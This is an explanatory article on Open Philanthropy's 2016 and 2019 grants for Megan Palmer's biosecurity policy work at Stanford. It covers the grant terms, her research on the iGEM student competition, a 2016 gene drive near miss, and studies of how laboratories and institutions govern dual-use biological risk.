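# Open Philanthropy's grants for Megan Palmer's biosecurity policy work at Stanford

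## The two grants: amounts, terms and stated aims

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants to Stanford University for the work of Megan Palmer, a biological engineer who had moved into policy. The first was for $643,415, in October 2016, and the second for $1,625,000, in January 2019. Both went to Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) to support research on governing biotechnology. Open Philanthropy singled out one project, a study of the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), in which student teams build synthetic biology projects each year.

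Synthetic biology uses engineering methods to design and build biological parts and organisms. Vieira's interview with Palmer, *We must build a world where everyone, everywhere, can build with biology*, describes uses from medicine to manufacturing and mentions the worry that the field may also allow new forms of misuse. Biosafety means preventing accidental harm from biological work, such as a laboratory infection, while biosecurity means preventing deliberate misuse of biological materials, tools and knowledge. "Dual use" describes research or tools that have beneficial uses but could also cause harm. GiveWell's *Biosecurity* (2014) gives the example of research aiming to make the H5N1 bird flu virus pass between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu experiments. Such work might help scientists prepare for a pandemic, but it might also start one, through an accident or through misuse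 by someone who reads the research. Funders often use "biosecurity" to cover natural pandemics too, as GiveWell does in that report.

### Why the funder took up biosecurity

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), so the first Palmer grant predates the separation. On 18 November 2025 it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, and said its mission had not changed (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

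Open Philanthropy's interest in biology goes back to GiveWell's January 2014 overview. The US government had spent about $5.6 billion on civilian biosecurity in 2012, but less than a tenth of that went to programmes devoted solely to biosecurity. Foundations spent very little. The Sloan Foundation had put $44 million into the field between 2000 and 2010 and then stopped. The Skoll Global Threats Fund, the only funder GiveWell knew of with a dedicated programme, spent roughly $1.5 million in 2011. GiveWell listed stronger oversight of dual use research and "cultural norms of caution amongst researchers" among the things a new donor might fund. Open Philanthropy asked Palmer to study similar topics nearly three years later.

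Berger's June 2014 post, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, argued that catastrophic risks score well on importance and on lack of competing donors, but badly on tractability, because a philanthropist "would likely struggle to know whether they were making a difference". Berger thought the first two considerations outweighed the third. By early 2015 Open Philanthropy had ranked biosecurity first among the catastrophic risks it might work on, partly because some preparations would help against natural pandemics now and engineered ones later.

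Claire Zabel, the programme officer who investigated the second Palmer grant, gave the fullest account of Open Philanthropy's thinking in the period between the two grants. In *Biosecurity as an EA Cause Area*, a talk to followers of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources), Zabel (2017) said the concern was events that might kill hundreds of millions of people or more. Her best guess was that deliberate attacks were the largest source of this risk, followed by laboratory accidents and then natural outbreaks. She said that gene editing was improving and DNA synthesis was getting cheaper faster than governments or norms could adapt. She also said that the field had been short of money for years, that people had left it, and that young people had trouble getting in. She presented all of this as preliminary.

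### Palmer, CISAC and iGEM

Stanford University's *Megan J. Palmer* lists a first degree in engineering chemistry from Queen's University in Canada, a doctorate in biological engineering from MIT, and a postdoctoral position in Stanford's bioengineering department. She then spent five years as a deputy director of Synberc, a multi-university synthetic biology research centre funded by the National Science Foundation, where she ran the policy work. A biography from ASU College of Law (2013) describes her as directing projects on safety, security, property rights and the governance of the research community. It also lists her as affiliated with CISAC and as the organiser of LEAP, a leadership workshop that later became a fellowship. Her tie to CISAC and her interest in training scientists therefore predate Open Philanthropy's funding.

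CISAC is a research centre for security and international cooperation within Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. Palmer became a senior research scholar there and held a fellowship in international security. It was an unusual place to work for someone with her degrees, but it made sense because she wanted to treat laboratory practice as a security question.

iGEM was large by the time of the second grant. In 2019, by Stanford's figures, more than 6,000 students took part, in 353 teams from 48 countries. Palmer also knew it from the inside. The same profile, which appears to date from 2020, credits her with ten years of leading programmes in safety, security and social responsibility for the competition, which would put her start around 2010. She was therefore proposing to study an institution that she helped to run. That gave her access and a working knowledge of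 the rules that an outsider would have needed years to acquire. It also gave her a stake in the answer, since a finding that iGEM failed to make students careful would have reflected on her own programmes. Open Philanthropy did not discuss the point in public.

### Terms and money

Good Ventures' *Center for International Security and Cooperation* dates the first award to October 2016, and Open Philanthropy (2016) announced it the following month. The award was for two years of support, renewable for a third if progress was satisfactory. Open Philanthropy named no investigator for it. For the second award, Open Philanthropy named Zabel as the investigator, set the length at three years and described the money as a renewal of the October 2016 support. It also called this award a "gift". American universities often use that word for money with fewer reporting duties than a grant, but Open Philanthropy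 published no terms that show whether it meant anything by the change. Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, lists both awards, which suggests that it paid for both.

The two grants total $2,268,415. If the first covered two years, Palmer's work received about $322,000 a year initially and about $542,000 a year afterwards, a rise of roughly two-thirds. If the first grant's $643,415 included the optional third year, the initial rate was about $214,000 a year, and the second grant raised it to two and a half times that amount. The first reading fits the announcement's wording better.

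It is less clear what happened to the optional third year. The first two years, counted from October 2016, ended in October 2018. The new, larger grant followed about three months later, so it probably replaced the extension. Renewing at a higher rate implies that somebody at Open Philanthropy thought the work was going well, but Open Philanthropy did not publish that judgement or the standard behind it.

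By about 2020 Palmer had left her CISAC post to become executive director of Bio Policy & Leadership Initiatives in Stanford's bioengineering department. She remained a CISAC affiliate and ran a biosecurity programme jointly with CISAC's parent institute. The second gift, made to CISAC, still had perhaps two years to run. There is no public record of whether the money moved with her or stayed at CISAC to pay for staff. She later joined the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, and CISAC's *Megan Palmer* lists her as senior director of public impact there. *Dr. Megan Palmer*, a profile from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists the Stanford directorship as a former role.

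No later grant in her name is known. As of November 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of its 25 newest biosecurity grants had no entry for Palmer or CISAC, but the list went back only to about 2023. Open Philanthropy also gave Stanford $198,000 for a biosecurity workshop for congressional staff, but it named no organiser, so the grant does not belong in Palmer's total. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* puts the whole programme at more than 140 grants and $260 million. Palmer's two grants make up a little under one per cent of that money.

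### What the money was for

Both announcements open with the same broad aims of improving the governance of biological science and reducing the risk that people misuse advanced biotechnology. Their descriptions of the iGEM work differ. In 2016 Open Philanthropy described a study of past, current and future iGEM competitions, one of several projects Palmer had in mind. The study would examine what leads people starting careers in science or engineering to care about biosafety and biosecurity, and how to sustain that concern throughout their careers. In 2019 Open Philanthropy wanted her to continue and extend a study of participants' attitudes, to learn how "institutional environments, safety practices or competition incentives" might motivate them.

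The later question is narrower and much easier to answer. A researcher can survey students during a competition year, compare teams from different universities, and see whether attitudes vary with local safety practice or with what the judges reward. She would have to follow the same people for a decade or more to find out whether values last, preferably alongside similar people who never entered iGEM. The 2019 text doesn't mention duration. Open Philanthropy may have dropped the longer aim or left it out of a short paragraph. The difference matters for judging the results, because a student who fills in a safety form to win a medal may stop caring about safety once there are no medals.

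Neither announcement explains how the grant is supposed to produce its effect, but one can infer the reasoning from Open Philanthropy's other writing. More people are becoming able to engineer organisms, and laws change slowly, so much depends on the judgement of the people doing the laboratory work. iGEM reaches thousands of them before their habits are fixed. If research shows which rules, incentives and surroundings make students careful, iGEM can adopt them, universities and companies can copy them, and the students can stay careful when they run their own laboratories.

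The weakest step is probably the last one, from careful scientists to fewer catastrophes. In her 2017 talk, Zabel said that more of the risk came from people with bad intentions than from well-meaning researchers. A course in responsibility will not change an attacker's intentions, but it could still make attacks harder, because careful scientists are less likely to create or publish dual-use work that an attacker needs, and more likely to notice a colleague who worries them. That is plausible, but it makes the outcome depend more on the least careful people than on typical ones. Zabel (2018), in *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)*, made a similar point about releasing hazardous information. If everyone shared whatever seemed fine to them, she said, the field would "only be as safe as our least cautious person". By that reasoning, a programme that raised average concern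 among iGEM students but did not change a reckless few would achieve less than a survey average suggests.

Open Philanthropy may also have had a reason to fund Palmer that was unrelated to iGEM. In 2017 Zabel said that it was keen to support people who seemed to be coming to share its concern about the very largest biological risks. Palmer fits that description, since CISAC lists a July 2017 article on defining global catastrophic biological risks among her publications. Both grants were for "Megan Palmer's work on biosecurity", a phrase broad enough to cover anything she chose to do in the field. Supporting a promising person in a field with few people is a reasonable bet, but it leaves few deliverables to check. In the same 2018 talk, some months before the second grant, Zabel said that she and her colleagues had no strong view on whether scientific or policy work in biosecurity was more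 valuable.

### The separate grants to iGEM

While Open Philanthropy was paying Palmer to study iGEM, it also paid the iGEM Foundation, which runs the competition, to improve its safety and security work.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Length | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | iGEM Foundation | $520,000 | 3 years | A safety and security post; a pilot workshop |
| October 2016 | CISAC, for Palmer | $643,415 | 2 years, renewable for a third | Biosecurity policy research, including a study of iGEM |
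| November 2018 | iGEM Foundation | $420,000 | 2 years | Safety and security work under Piers Millett |
| January 2019 | CISAC, for Palmer | $1,625,000 | 3 years | Continuing and extending the iGEM study |
| April 2020 | iGEM Foundation | $940,000 | 2 years | More staff; workshops on biosafety and biosecurity |

The three iGEM grants add up to $1,880,000, somewhat less than Palmer's two. Open Philanthropy published a budget for the first iGEM grant: $450,000 for three years of a new employee's salary and $70,000 for the workshop. It argued that students might be handling dangerous materials, that the competition could show what was becoming possible in synthetic biology and where safeguards were missing, and that iGEM could be used to test policies, such as a government's new biosecurity rule. Its stated reservation was that the competition itself might take up all of the new employee's time.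 It planned to talk with iGEM staff roughly every six months and possibly carry out a fuller evaluation towards the end.

The Palmer announcements include almost none of this. They give a sentence on why her research suited the funder's goals, but no budget, no reservations and no plan for follow-up beyond the condition on the third year. Her first grant was larger than iGEM's and came only five months later, so size does not explain the difference, but the funder's habits may. Open Philanthropy (2017) said that it was writing about its $16 million grant to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security because the grant was its largest in the field so far, which implies that full explanations had become the exception. Open Philanthropy gave iGEM's 2018 renewal, which Zabel also investigated, a single paragraph, and its page on the 2020 grant, *iGEM*, is scarcely longer.

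Coefficient Giving says that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less informative when the goal is something like reducing the chance of catastrophic bioterrorism, so it relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. Readers should therefore not expect a calculation of lives saved per dollar. The funder stated intermediate goals plainly for its 2016 iGEM grant, but for Palmer's work it did not say how much money would go to the iGEM study and how much to everything else, what would count as satisfactory progress, or what it expected anyone to do with the findings. The overlap with the iGEM grants also makes the effect of Palmer's work harder to identify. If students at the competition did become more careful after 2016, the new safety staff are as likely a cause as any research by Palmer.

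## What the iGEM research examined and found

iGEM leaves an unusually full record of how young scientists work. Teams register in spring, receive a standard set of biological parts called BioBricks, build their projects over the summer and present them to judges in the autumn at an event called the Jamboree. Panels of about six volunteer experts give bronze, silver or gold medals to every team that meets the published requirements, and separate prizes to the best teams. Each team must also document its work on a public website, or wiki, and the wiki software stores every edit with its author and time.

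iGEM's organisers write the rules and run a new competition every year, so they can change a medal requirement or a safety rule and see within months whether teams behave differently. A national regulator can rarely do this. *What do we do?*, a page from Stanford Bio.Polis, the policy initiative that Palmer led, presents the iGEM research as a way to understand how people "conceptualize, organize and incentivize responsible innovation".

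### The safety system and Palmer's part in it

In 2019, the first year of Palmer's second grant, iGEM published a White List of organisms, parts and activities that teams could use freely. For anything else, a team had to submit a Check-In Form and wait for approval from the Safety and Security Committee, whose volunteer specialists included current and former regulators. iGEM's *Safety Rules* (2019) banned organisms from the two most dangerous of the four standard risk groups, work in the two highest-containment types of laboratory, and any release of a project outside the laboratory.

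Every team also had to complete a safety form describing its risks and how it would manage them. iGEM's *Safety and Security Hub* (2019) gives a June deadline for the first version and a September deadline for the final one, which the team's principal investigator had to sign. *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity*, an article about iGEM's experience, describes the screening. One contractor used software to check the teams' parts for hazardous sequences. Certified biorisk professionals at a second contractor read the projects for hazards the students had missed, once as most teams were starting laboratory work and again when most had finished it. Serious concerns went to the committee.

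In a 2018 example from the article, a European team asked to use a gene from the bacterium that causes typhoid, but its Check-In Form named a related strain. When iGEM asked about the mismatch, the team worked out that it wanted the gene from the related strain. The committee and the team's institution then approved the work.

iGEM could disqualify a team that broke the rules and report it to its university. It also rewarded good safety work with a special award and wrote safety into the medal requirements. iGEM's account of its first 20 years suggests that the medals had some influence. From 2008, teams had to answer biosafety questions to qualify for any medal. That year 16% of teams had a safety section on their wiki, and the share rose to 74% in 2009 and 100% in 2011. The medal rule may not deserve all the credit, because iGEM added a safety award in 2010 and a formal screening process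 in 2011. A count of safety sections also says nothing about how much thought went into them.

Alongside its safety rules, iGEM runs a programme called Human Practices. iGEM's *Practices Hub* (2015) quotes Peter Carr, the director of judging, who defined it as the study of how a project affects the world and is affected by it. The programme covers ethics, security, environmental effects and discussion with the public. By 2018, a team had to show careful thought about whether its project was responsible and good for the world to win a silver medal.

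Palmer directed Human Practices as a volunteer. iGEM's *Human Practices Committee* (2018) names her as director and describes an executive committee that advised the foundation on judging criteria. iGEM (2017) lists her as a member of its safety committee. She therefore had a role in both the judging criteria and the safety programme.

### The study of teams

Palmer's most substantial published study of the competition, *iGEM: a model system for team science and innovation* (Santolini, Blondel, Palmer and colleagues, 2023), is about what makes teams succeed. It covers 2,406 team entries between 2004 and 2018, counting a team again each year it took part. For 2,278 of the entries, from 2008 onwards, it also includes wiki histories, totalling 2,577,845 edits by 13,654 people.

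In the acknowledgements, the authors write that Open Philanthropy's support for Palmer "enabled her and members of her research team to help conduct this research". They do not say which of the two grants paid for it or how much it cost. They also credit a fellowship for Marc Santolini, supported by the Bettencourt Schueller Foundation, and a grant from the French national research agency.

The researchers built two kinds of network from the wikis. Within each team, they linked people to the wiki sections they had edited, using sections as a rough stand-in for tasks. Most sections had only one editor, few had more than eight, and about a fifth of a team's editors did most of the editing. To map links between teams, the researchers searched each wiki for the names of other teams and counted the sentences that mentioned them. They had to remove false matches, such as references to the MIT software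 licence, because MIT also enters a team.

Because a mention does not prove that two teams worked together, the researchers checked mentions against a list of significant collaborations at the 2015 competition, which students on the 2016 Waterloo team had compiled by hand for their own project. Mentions matched the list with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.87. This means that a randomly chosen pair of teams on the list had an 87% chance of having more mentions than a randomly chosen pair not on it, counting a tie as half. A useless measure would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1, so mentions are a good guide to who worked with whom.

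Santolini and colleagues then ranked each team's result on a six-step scale, from no medal to winning the competition, and looked for features associated with success. The table gives some of their correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship.

| Feature of the team | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Gold medal the year before | 0.37 |
| Number of people editing the wiki | 0.35 |
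| How deeply the team sits in the network of collaborations | 0.29 |
| Number of wiki sections | 0.27 |
| Number of instructors | 0.22 |
| Share of members who had taken part before | 0.14 |
| Number of students in the team | 0.08 |
| No links to any other team | −0.15 |

These correlations are modest. Even a gold medal the year before accounts for only about 14% of the variation in results (the square of the correlation). Having more editors was associated with better results in teams with fewer than 12 editors, but there was no detectable association in larger teams. Large teams did better when more of their members worked on the main sections together. The paper leaves the causes to later research, which is sensible because judges score the wiki, and a team with more people writing it will tend to have more to show them.

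The researchers also followed the 429 teams, out of 1,075 distinct teams, that entered more than once. On average, these teams' results improved over their first three attempts and then levelled off. Teams that won no medal in their first year did about 30% worse in the long run than teams that began with gold. The researchers call this a lock-in effect, but it could also reflect lasting differences between universities, such as money or laboratory space, that existed before the first competition. Among 160 teams that began with a bronze medal or none, 73 later won gold, and they tended to adopt the habits of successful teams a year or more before their results improved.

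### A change in the medal rules

The study's clearest evidence on incentives comes from two changes to the medal rules. Helping another team had been one way to qualify for gold. In 2015 iGEM began requiring teams to meet two gold requirements instead of one, which gave more teams a reason to help another. In 2016 it moved helping another team to the silver requirements, so teams had to collaborate to earn silver.

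Collaboration increased across the competition. Santolini and colleagues found that the minimum level of connection between teams rose while the maximum stayed the same. One would expect a requirement to have this effect, because it gives reluctant teams a reason to collaborate, while enthusiastic teams already do. A safety rule that worked the same way would reach the least cautious people, whom Zabel had identified as the weak point.

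The evidence is limited, though, because the rules applied to every team at once, leaving no comparison group. The rules also gave teams a reason to report help they might previously have given without mentioning. The check against the Waterloo list covered only 2015. Some of the increase is probably real, because teams had to satisfy the judges that they had collaborated, but the study doesn't separate more collaboration from better reporting of it. The authors suggest the rule change as a subject for future causal research.

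Collaboration is also distinct from safety. A similar comparison could show whether teams dealt with risk differently after iGEM changed its Human Practices requirements. The authors say that iGEM's rewards for social responsibility "could offer insights into scientific governance", but they did not analyse those rewards.

### The missing study of attitudes

Open Philanthropy described the 2019 work as a study of participants' attitudes, but Palmer's group does not appear to have published any survey or interview study of what iGEM students think about safety or how their views change. The group may have collected such data and used it privately to advise iGEM, but without publication, outsiders can't tell what it found.

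The wiki study can't fill this gap. An edit history can show that a student wrote a safety section in September, but not whether the student cared about safety or would have written it without a medal at stake. Many participants do not appear in the edit histories, since the team rosters list 30,972 people, more than twice the number who edited a wiki. The researchers also tracked teams over several years by name and host institution, although the students changed. Their results on learning may therefore show what a university's programme retains, but not whether a former member is still careful ten years later, which was closer to Open Philanthropy's question in 2016.

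Working with wikis made sense because, as Santolini and colleagues point out, surveys often get low response rates and rarely reach the same people twice. But a survey at iGEM might well have overcome both problems, since every team already had to submit a safety form twice a season. Students might have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted, so a good survey would have needed to be anonymous and separate from judging. Even an imperfect survey, repeated over several years, would have come closer to the stated purpose of the grants than the wiki research did.

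Palmer acknowledged the wider problem in the abstract for a talk, the Innovative Genomics Institute's *Megan Palmer Seminar*, where she wrote of a "dearth of frameworks" for evaluating ways to promote responsibility. She later returned to iGEM with different colleagues. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer's *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025) took up the lack of evidence on how far reviewers agree about a project's risks. That question is useful, but it doesn't address the values of the students who build the projects.

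### The gene drive near miss

Palmer's other main publication on iGEM is a case study of a safety failure involving gene drives. An ordinary gene passes to about half of an organism's offspring. A gene drive is a genetic system that raises that share, so a trait can spread through a wild population over generations. Researchers hope to use gene drives against disease-carrying mosquitoes, but an escaped drive could cross borders and alter an ecosystem.

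*iGEM and Gene Drives* (Millett, Alexanian and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2016 iGEM project in which a University of Minnesota team tried to build a gene drive in yeast, along with a second drive to reverse its effects. iGEM's safety committee had discussed gene drives in September 2015 and assumed it had several years to write a policy, but the project came only 11 months after a key paper demonstrated the technique in yeast. The students got some components to work but did not produce a functioning drive. They had thought about the environmental and ethical issues, and leading gene drive researchers told the press that the project was not dangerous.

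iGEM counted it as a near miss because none of its checks had worked. The organisers learned about the gene drive only when the team arrived to present it. The outside professional who reviewed the team's safety form had not flagged it. The university's biosafety office had no reporting requirement for gene drives, and nobody had told it about the project. iGEM's screening looked for pathogens, toxins, invasive species and other familiar hazards, and harmless laboratory yeast was none of these.

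Committee members drafted a policy at that year's Jamboree, and iGEM published it in February 2017. Teams could not work on gene drives without a special exception. To get one, they had to convince the committee that the work was safe, follow published laboratory safeguards and join a call with experts, including an experienced gene drive researcher and a current or former regulator. iGEM also had several ways to catch undeclared work, including safety forms and reviews of the wikis.

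The definition of a gene drive needed correcting because three teams in 2017 and three more in 2018 declared projects that turned out not to be gene drives. Millett and colleagues put this down to the limits of a definition based on function. The wording probably contributed too, since the 2017 text could be read to cover any use of the gene-editing enzyme Cas9 in the genome of a sexually reproducing organism, which would include much ordinary gene editing. The 2019 version began with the purpose of a drive, which is to bias inheritance, and excluded random insertions and cell lines that can't reproduce sexually. According to the case study, no team has declared a gene drive since.

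The authors drew six lessons for governments, and for the United States in particular:

1. Gene drives need special attention, because they could have very wide effects and nobody yet knows how best to assess risks that cross borders and generations.
2. Rules should adapt as the technology changes, and organisations should not wait for formal regulation before making their own.
3. Review by individual experts is not enough. There are few gene drive experts, they can be wrong, and they may lack other relevant kinds of knowledge.
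4. Existing biosafety and biosecurity reviews may miss gene drives in practice even when the rules cover them on paper.
5. Risk management should include discussion of values and of what the work means for the people it might affect.
6. Governments need to look regularly for new technologies that could cause trouble for their rules.

The fourth lesson has the best support, because the Minnesota project got past both iGEM and a university with its own biosafety office. The case for adaptive rules is also fairly strong, since iGEM revised its definition after seeing the false alarms. Looking ahead did not prevent the near miss, because the committee had spotted gene drives a year earlier but still had no rule when it needed one. Its earlier discussions helped it write one quickly afterwards.

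It's harder to say how well the new policy works. No team has carried out gene drive research at iGEM since 2016, and the authors acknowledge that the extra paperwork may have discouraged students. That may be a good result for a student competition, but a country that wants the benefits of gene drives would need to know whether the process can also approve good projects. No team is known to have tried to build a gene drive without declaring it, so the new detection system hasn't had a known test either.

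The case study has no funding statement, so its connection to Palmer's grants is unclear. Its lead author, Piers Millett, ran iGEM's safety programme, which Open Philanthropy was funding separately.

### Insiders and student teams

All six authors of the case study either worked for iGEM or had served on its safety committee. To their credit, they published an account of their own system failing at every stage. But they also chose which failure to write about and judged the response themselves. An outsider might have asked why a committee that discussed gene drives in 2015 did not at least add a question about them to the 2016 safety form. *Developing a Comprehensive, Adaptive, and International Biosafety and Biosecurity Program*, an earlier article on the safety programme by Millett, Binz and colleagues (2019), declared a potential conflict of interest because all its authors, including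 Palmer, sat on the same committee.

Palmer's position is less of a problem for the team study because it counts edits, mentions and medals, which leave less room for a sympathetic reading than a narrative does. The researchers also released the anonymised data. They kept the collection code private to protect participants but offered it to laboratories with suitable approval. Her role may still have influenced which questions the researchers asked. The study did not test whether Human Practices makes students more responsible, the question in which she had the most at stake.

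It is also unclear how much student teams can teach us about professional laboratories, though Santolini and colleagues argue that the two are alike in the ways that matter for studying organisation. iGEM teams do complex, uncertain work in which members depend on one another. They mostly choose their own members, though location and institution limit the choice, and they are similar to professional teams in size and structure. They also aim to produce a proof of concept that experts will judge. Many former participants have started academic laboratories, and by 2021 alumni had founded 175 companies.

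Those arguments are reasonable for questions such as how large a team should be, but weaker for biosecurity. iGEM excludes the most dangerous organisms and laboratories, so studying its teams reveals little about how people behave around the highest risks. The students work in public for a single season, under organisers who set the medal criteria and can disqualify them, whereas companies often keep their work secret and academic scientists compete for publications and grants. The 2015 and 2016 rule changes suggest that people respond to a requirement when a reward they want depends on it. The closest equivalent for professional scientists might be a safety condition on research funding, but the iGEM data can't show whether they would respond the same way.

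## Research on governing risky biology

Palmer's group also studied how professional laboratories manage risk, along with the organisations that fund, supervise and publish their work. Most biosecurity rules rely on lists of dangerous organisms and experiments. Palmer and her co-authors argued that lists miss new risks, and that rule-makers should test their rules, compare them with alternatives and revise them.

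### The limits of self-governance

In 2015, before Open Philanthropy's funding, *Science* published "A more systematic approach to biological risk" by Palmer, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and David Relman, an infectious disease specialist who co-directed CISAC. They wanted biologists to reconsider the legacy of Asilomar, a 1975 conference in California where molecular biologists wrote guidelines for their own work on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources). Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the conference's model of scientists governing themselves mattered more than its specific rules.

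A Stanford CDDRL news article, *U.S. Needs a New Approach for Governance of Risky Research*, gives the three authors' reasons. More laboratories were creating new pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and US government laboratories had recently mishandled anthrax, bird flu, smallpox and Ebola samples. Researchers in New York, looking for a better way to study human disease, had put a gene-editing tool into a respiratory virus, which then caused cancer in mice. Relman considered the virus very dangerous and worried that the researchers had shown others how to make similar ones. Palmer called self-governance essential but said that, unchecked, it could lead to a "culture of invincibility over time". Fukuyama pointed to a conflict of interest at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which both promotes research and is supposed to stop dangerous research.

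The article proposed a senior official, such as a special assistant to the president, to oversee safety and security across the life sciences, with a supporting committee and enough regulatory authority to ensure accountability and information sharing. It also called for international cooperation, to keep countries from competing to do risky research, and for investment in centres that study oversight, of which CISAC was one. It said that measures of how well safety and security rules work were underdeveloped, a complaint that became central to the group's later work.

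### What lists miss

The US government wrote its policies on "dual use research of concern" after the H5N1 bird flu experiments. Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues (2021) explain in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* that these policies required federally funded institutions to assess dual-use risks only for seven classes of experiment on 15 biological agents, which did not include the virus that causes COVID-19. Meanwhile, scientists were publishing mutations that helped the virus escape antibodies and detailed instructions for building it in the laboratory. Musunuri and her co-authors, who included Palmer, thought most pandemic research was harmless but wanted someone to check the exceptions before publication.

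Some risks appear only after the work has begun. An article in Issues in Science and Technology (2025) describes a routine laboratory test that sometimes causes a microbe to grow excess surface filaments, which can make it more virulent. A committee that reviewed only the proposal would miss this risk. Other risks can arise without anyone handling an organism. Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Research Is Dual Use* describes drug researchers who spent years building artificial intelligence models to predict toxicity before a conference invitation led them to consider that such models could help design weapons.

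A small laboratory can check a list quickly, and two reviewers will usually get the same answer. Judging a project by its possible consequences takes more time and expertise, and reviewers may disagree. The practical question is how much judgement to add to the lists, and whether it would catch enough dangerous work to justify the extra effort.

### Governance as an experiment

Palmer returned to the subject in "Learning to Deal with Dual Use", published in *Science* in 2020. Stanford Bio.Polis summarises the paper as arguing that people must learn to manage misuse as quickly as they learn to engineer life. Musunuri and colleagues cite it in support of a "strong feedback loop between implementation, evaluation, and review". A government may not know whether laboratory scientists understand or follow its policy.

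A longer article, *Embrace experimentation in biosecurity governance*, followed in *Science* in April 2020. Evans, Beal and 16 colleagues, including Palmer, argued that nobody knows all the ways people might misuse biology or the best ways to stop them, so there is no reason to expect the first set of rules to be the best. Because a mistake could cause a pandemic, they wanted to find faults in the rules before a disaster exposed them.

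Evans and colleagues' method starts with the assumptions behind a rule. Export controls, for example, are based on the assumptions that dangerous knowledge comes in separate items, such as specimens or articles, and that the threat is probably abroad. They do little about a malicious employee in a domestic laboratory. The US dual-use policies are based on the assumption that scientists are best placed to govern themselves, although many have no training in spotting security risks. The researchers wanted policymakers to state such assumptions as hypotheses, decide in advance how to measure success, record difficult cases and near misses, and share the results with others trying similar approaches.

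Evans and colleagues describe the Federal Bureau of Investigation's (FBI) outreach as a missed opportunity. Around 2010 the FBI's biological unit decided to build relationships with universities, companies and amateur laboratories, because it thought biology was too widely dispersed to control from the top. The FBI collected data on scientists' views of law enforcement, but it did not decide at the start how to judge its outreach. Evans and colleagues suggest that structured feedback from the amateur laboratories would have helped. They consider iGEM a better example, because it revises its screening each year and published the lessons of its gene drive near miss. Evans, like Palmer, sat on iGEM's safety committee, as the article discloses.

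The authors concede that "experiment" is a loose term for this. Governments can't control all the conditions, many organisations carry out a policy at once, and nobody can let a security measure fail catastrophically to see what happens. Engineered pandemics are also so rare that no one could compare how often they happen under two sets of rules. Researchers would have to use substitutes, such as near misses or the share of risky projects that reviewers catch, though a rise in reported near misses might only mean that people had become more honest. The authors call for early signals of this kind but give few examples.

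According to this article's acknowledgements, Open Philanthropy supported Palmer and Jacob Jordan, who worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. Other funders supported Evans and the July 2019 workshop in Cambridge. Palmer's other 2020 article and the 2021 paper also came out during the three years of her second grant, but it is unclear whether the grant paid for her work on them.

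### The Biorisk Management Casebook

Evans and colleagues asked philanthropies and governments to fund a review of how biosecurity governance works in practice. Palmer and Evans were already planning something similar. In a paper presented at an NTI meeting in April 2019, they and Stella Hurtley of *Science* had proposed the Visibility Initiative for Responsible Science, which would help organisations share how they manage biological risks. The initiative's main product was *The Biorisk Management Casebook* (Greene, Brink and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at Stanford and Harvard.

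The researchers identified 380 organisations and narrowed them to 52 candidates with some evidence of a biorisk management practice. They approached 33, heard from 22, and completed nine case studies, eight of which they published. The published studies cover iGEM, the journal *Science*, the American Society for Microbiology's journals, Colorado State University's biosafety office, the US Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute, the MIT-Broad Foundry, and government biosecurity offices in Denmark and the Netherlands. The researchers also interviewed people from 12 more organisations, without linking practices to specific organisations.

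At the MIT-Broad Foundry, a synthetic biology laboratory, staff raise concerns with the director at laboratory meetings, and the director can call a committee for advice. The foundry's advisers included synthetic biologists, policy experts, police and members of the US defence and intelligence community. One person makes the final decision, which avoids deadlock when the experts disagree.

Greene and colleagues drew six findings from the whole group:

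1. **Responsibility is unclear.** Some funders and service providers assumed that research institutions would manage the risks, and many organisations lacked the staff or management support to do more themselves.
2. **General frameworks need adapting.** Many organisations still start from lists of agents or experiments. Some go further, such as the Dutch office, whose online questionnaire also asks about ecological, economic and social consequences.
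3. **Expertise is scarce.** Organisations often rely on a few volunteers, and several may consult the same people. Life scientists are overrepresented compared with experts in security, public health or social science.
4. **Organisations rarely write their practices down.** Some fear that, after an accident, a written procedure they had followed imperfectly would make them more liable.
5. **Unusual risks give each organisation little experience.** Pooling anonymous examples could help, as the US aviation system for reporting near misses does.
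6. **Sharing requires trust.** Some organisations wrongly believe that their practices are worse than everyone else's. Public universities may also be unable to promise confidentiality, because of open records laws.

The researchers suggested three initiatives in response. Organisations could try a standard format for recording how they manage a project's risks. They could also exchange practices privately through trusted networks. Training, professional networks and other resources could increase the supply of experts and connect them with organisations that need advice.

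Perhaps the study's most important result, reported among its limitations, is that the researchers found very few formal practices aimed at the deliberate misuse of knowledge from research. They had meant to study dual-use risk management, but this scarcity led them to widen the subject to biosafety and biosecurity in general. Even organisations chosen for their good practice therefore had little to teach about preventing deliberate attacks, which Open Philanthropy's Zabel had named as the largest source of catastrophic risk.

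NTI | bio, NTI's biological programme, paid for the Casebook and guided and oversaw the work. Its team included Jaime Yassif, who had earlier investigated biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy, including the one described in its *BioBricks Foundation — Biosecurity Activities at SB7.0*. Two Open Philanthropy employees gave interviews for the Casebook and two others gave advice. The Casebook credits only NTI | bio with financial support, though Palmer's second grant from Open Philanthropy may have covered some of her time on the project.

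### Later use

The Casebook names the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which NTI proposed in 2022, as well placed to support the three initiatives. At the launch, NTI wrote that organisations such as IBBIS "can" use the findings. IBBIS is not known to have adopted the case study template or carried out any of the initiatives. NTI's role as funder also makes the choice of IBBIS weaker evidence of outside demand than a request from an unrelated organisation would be.

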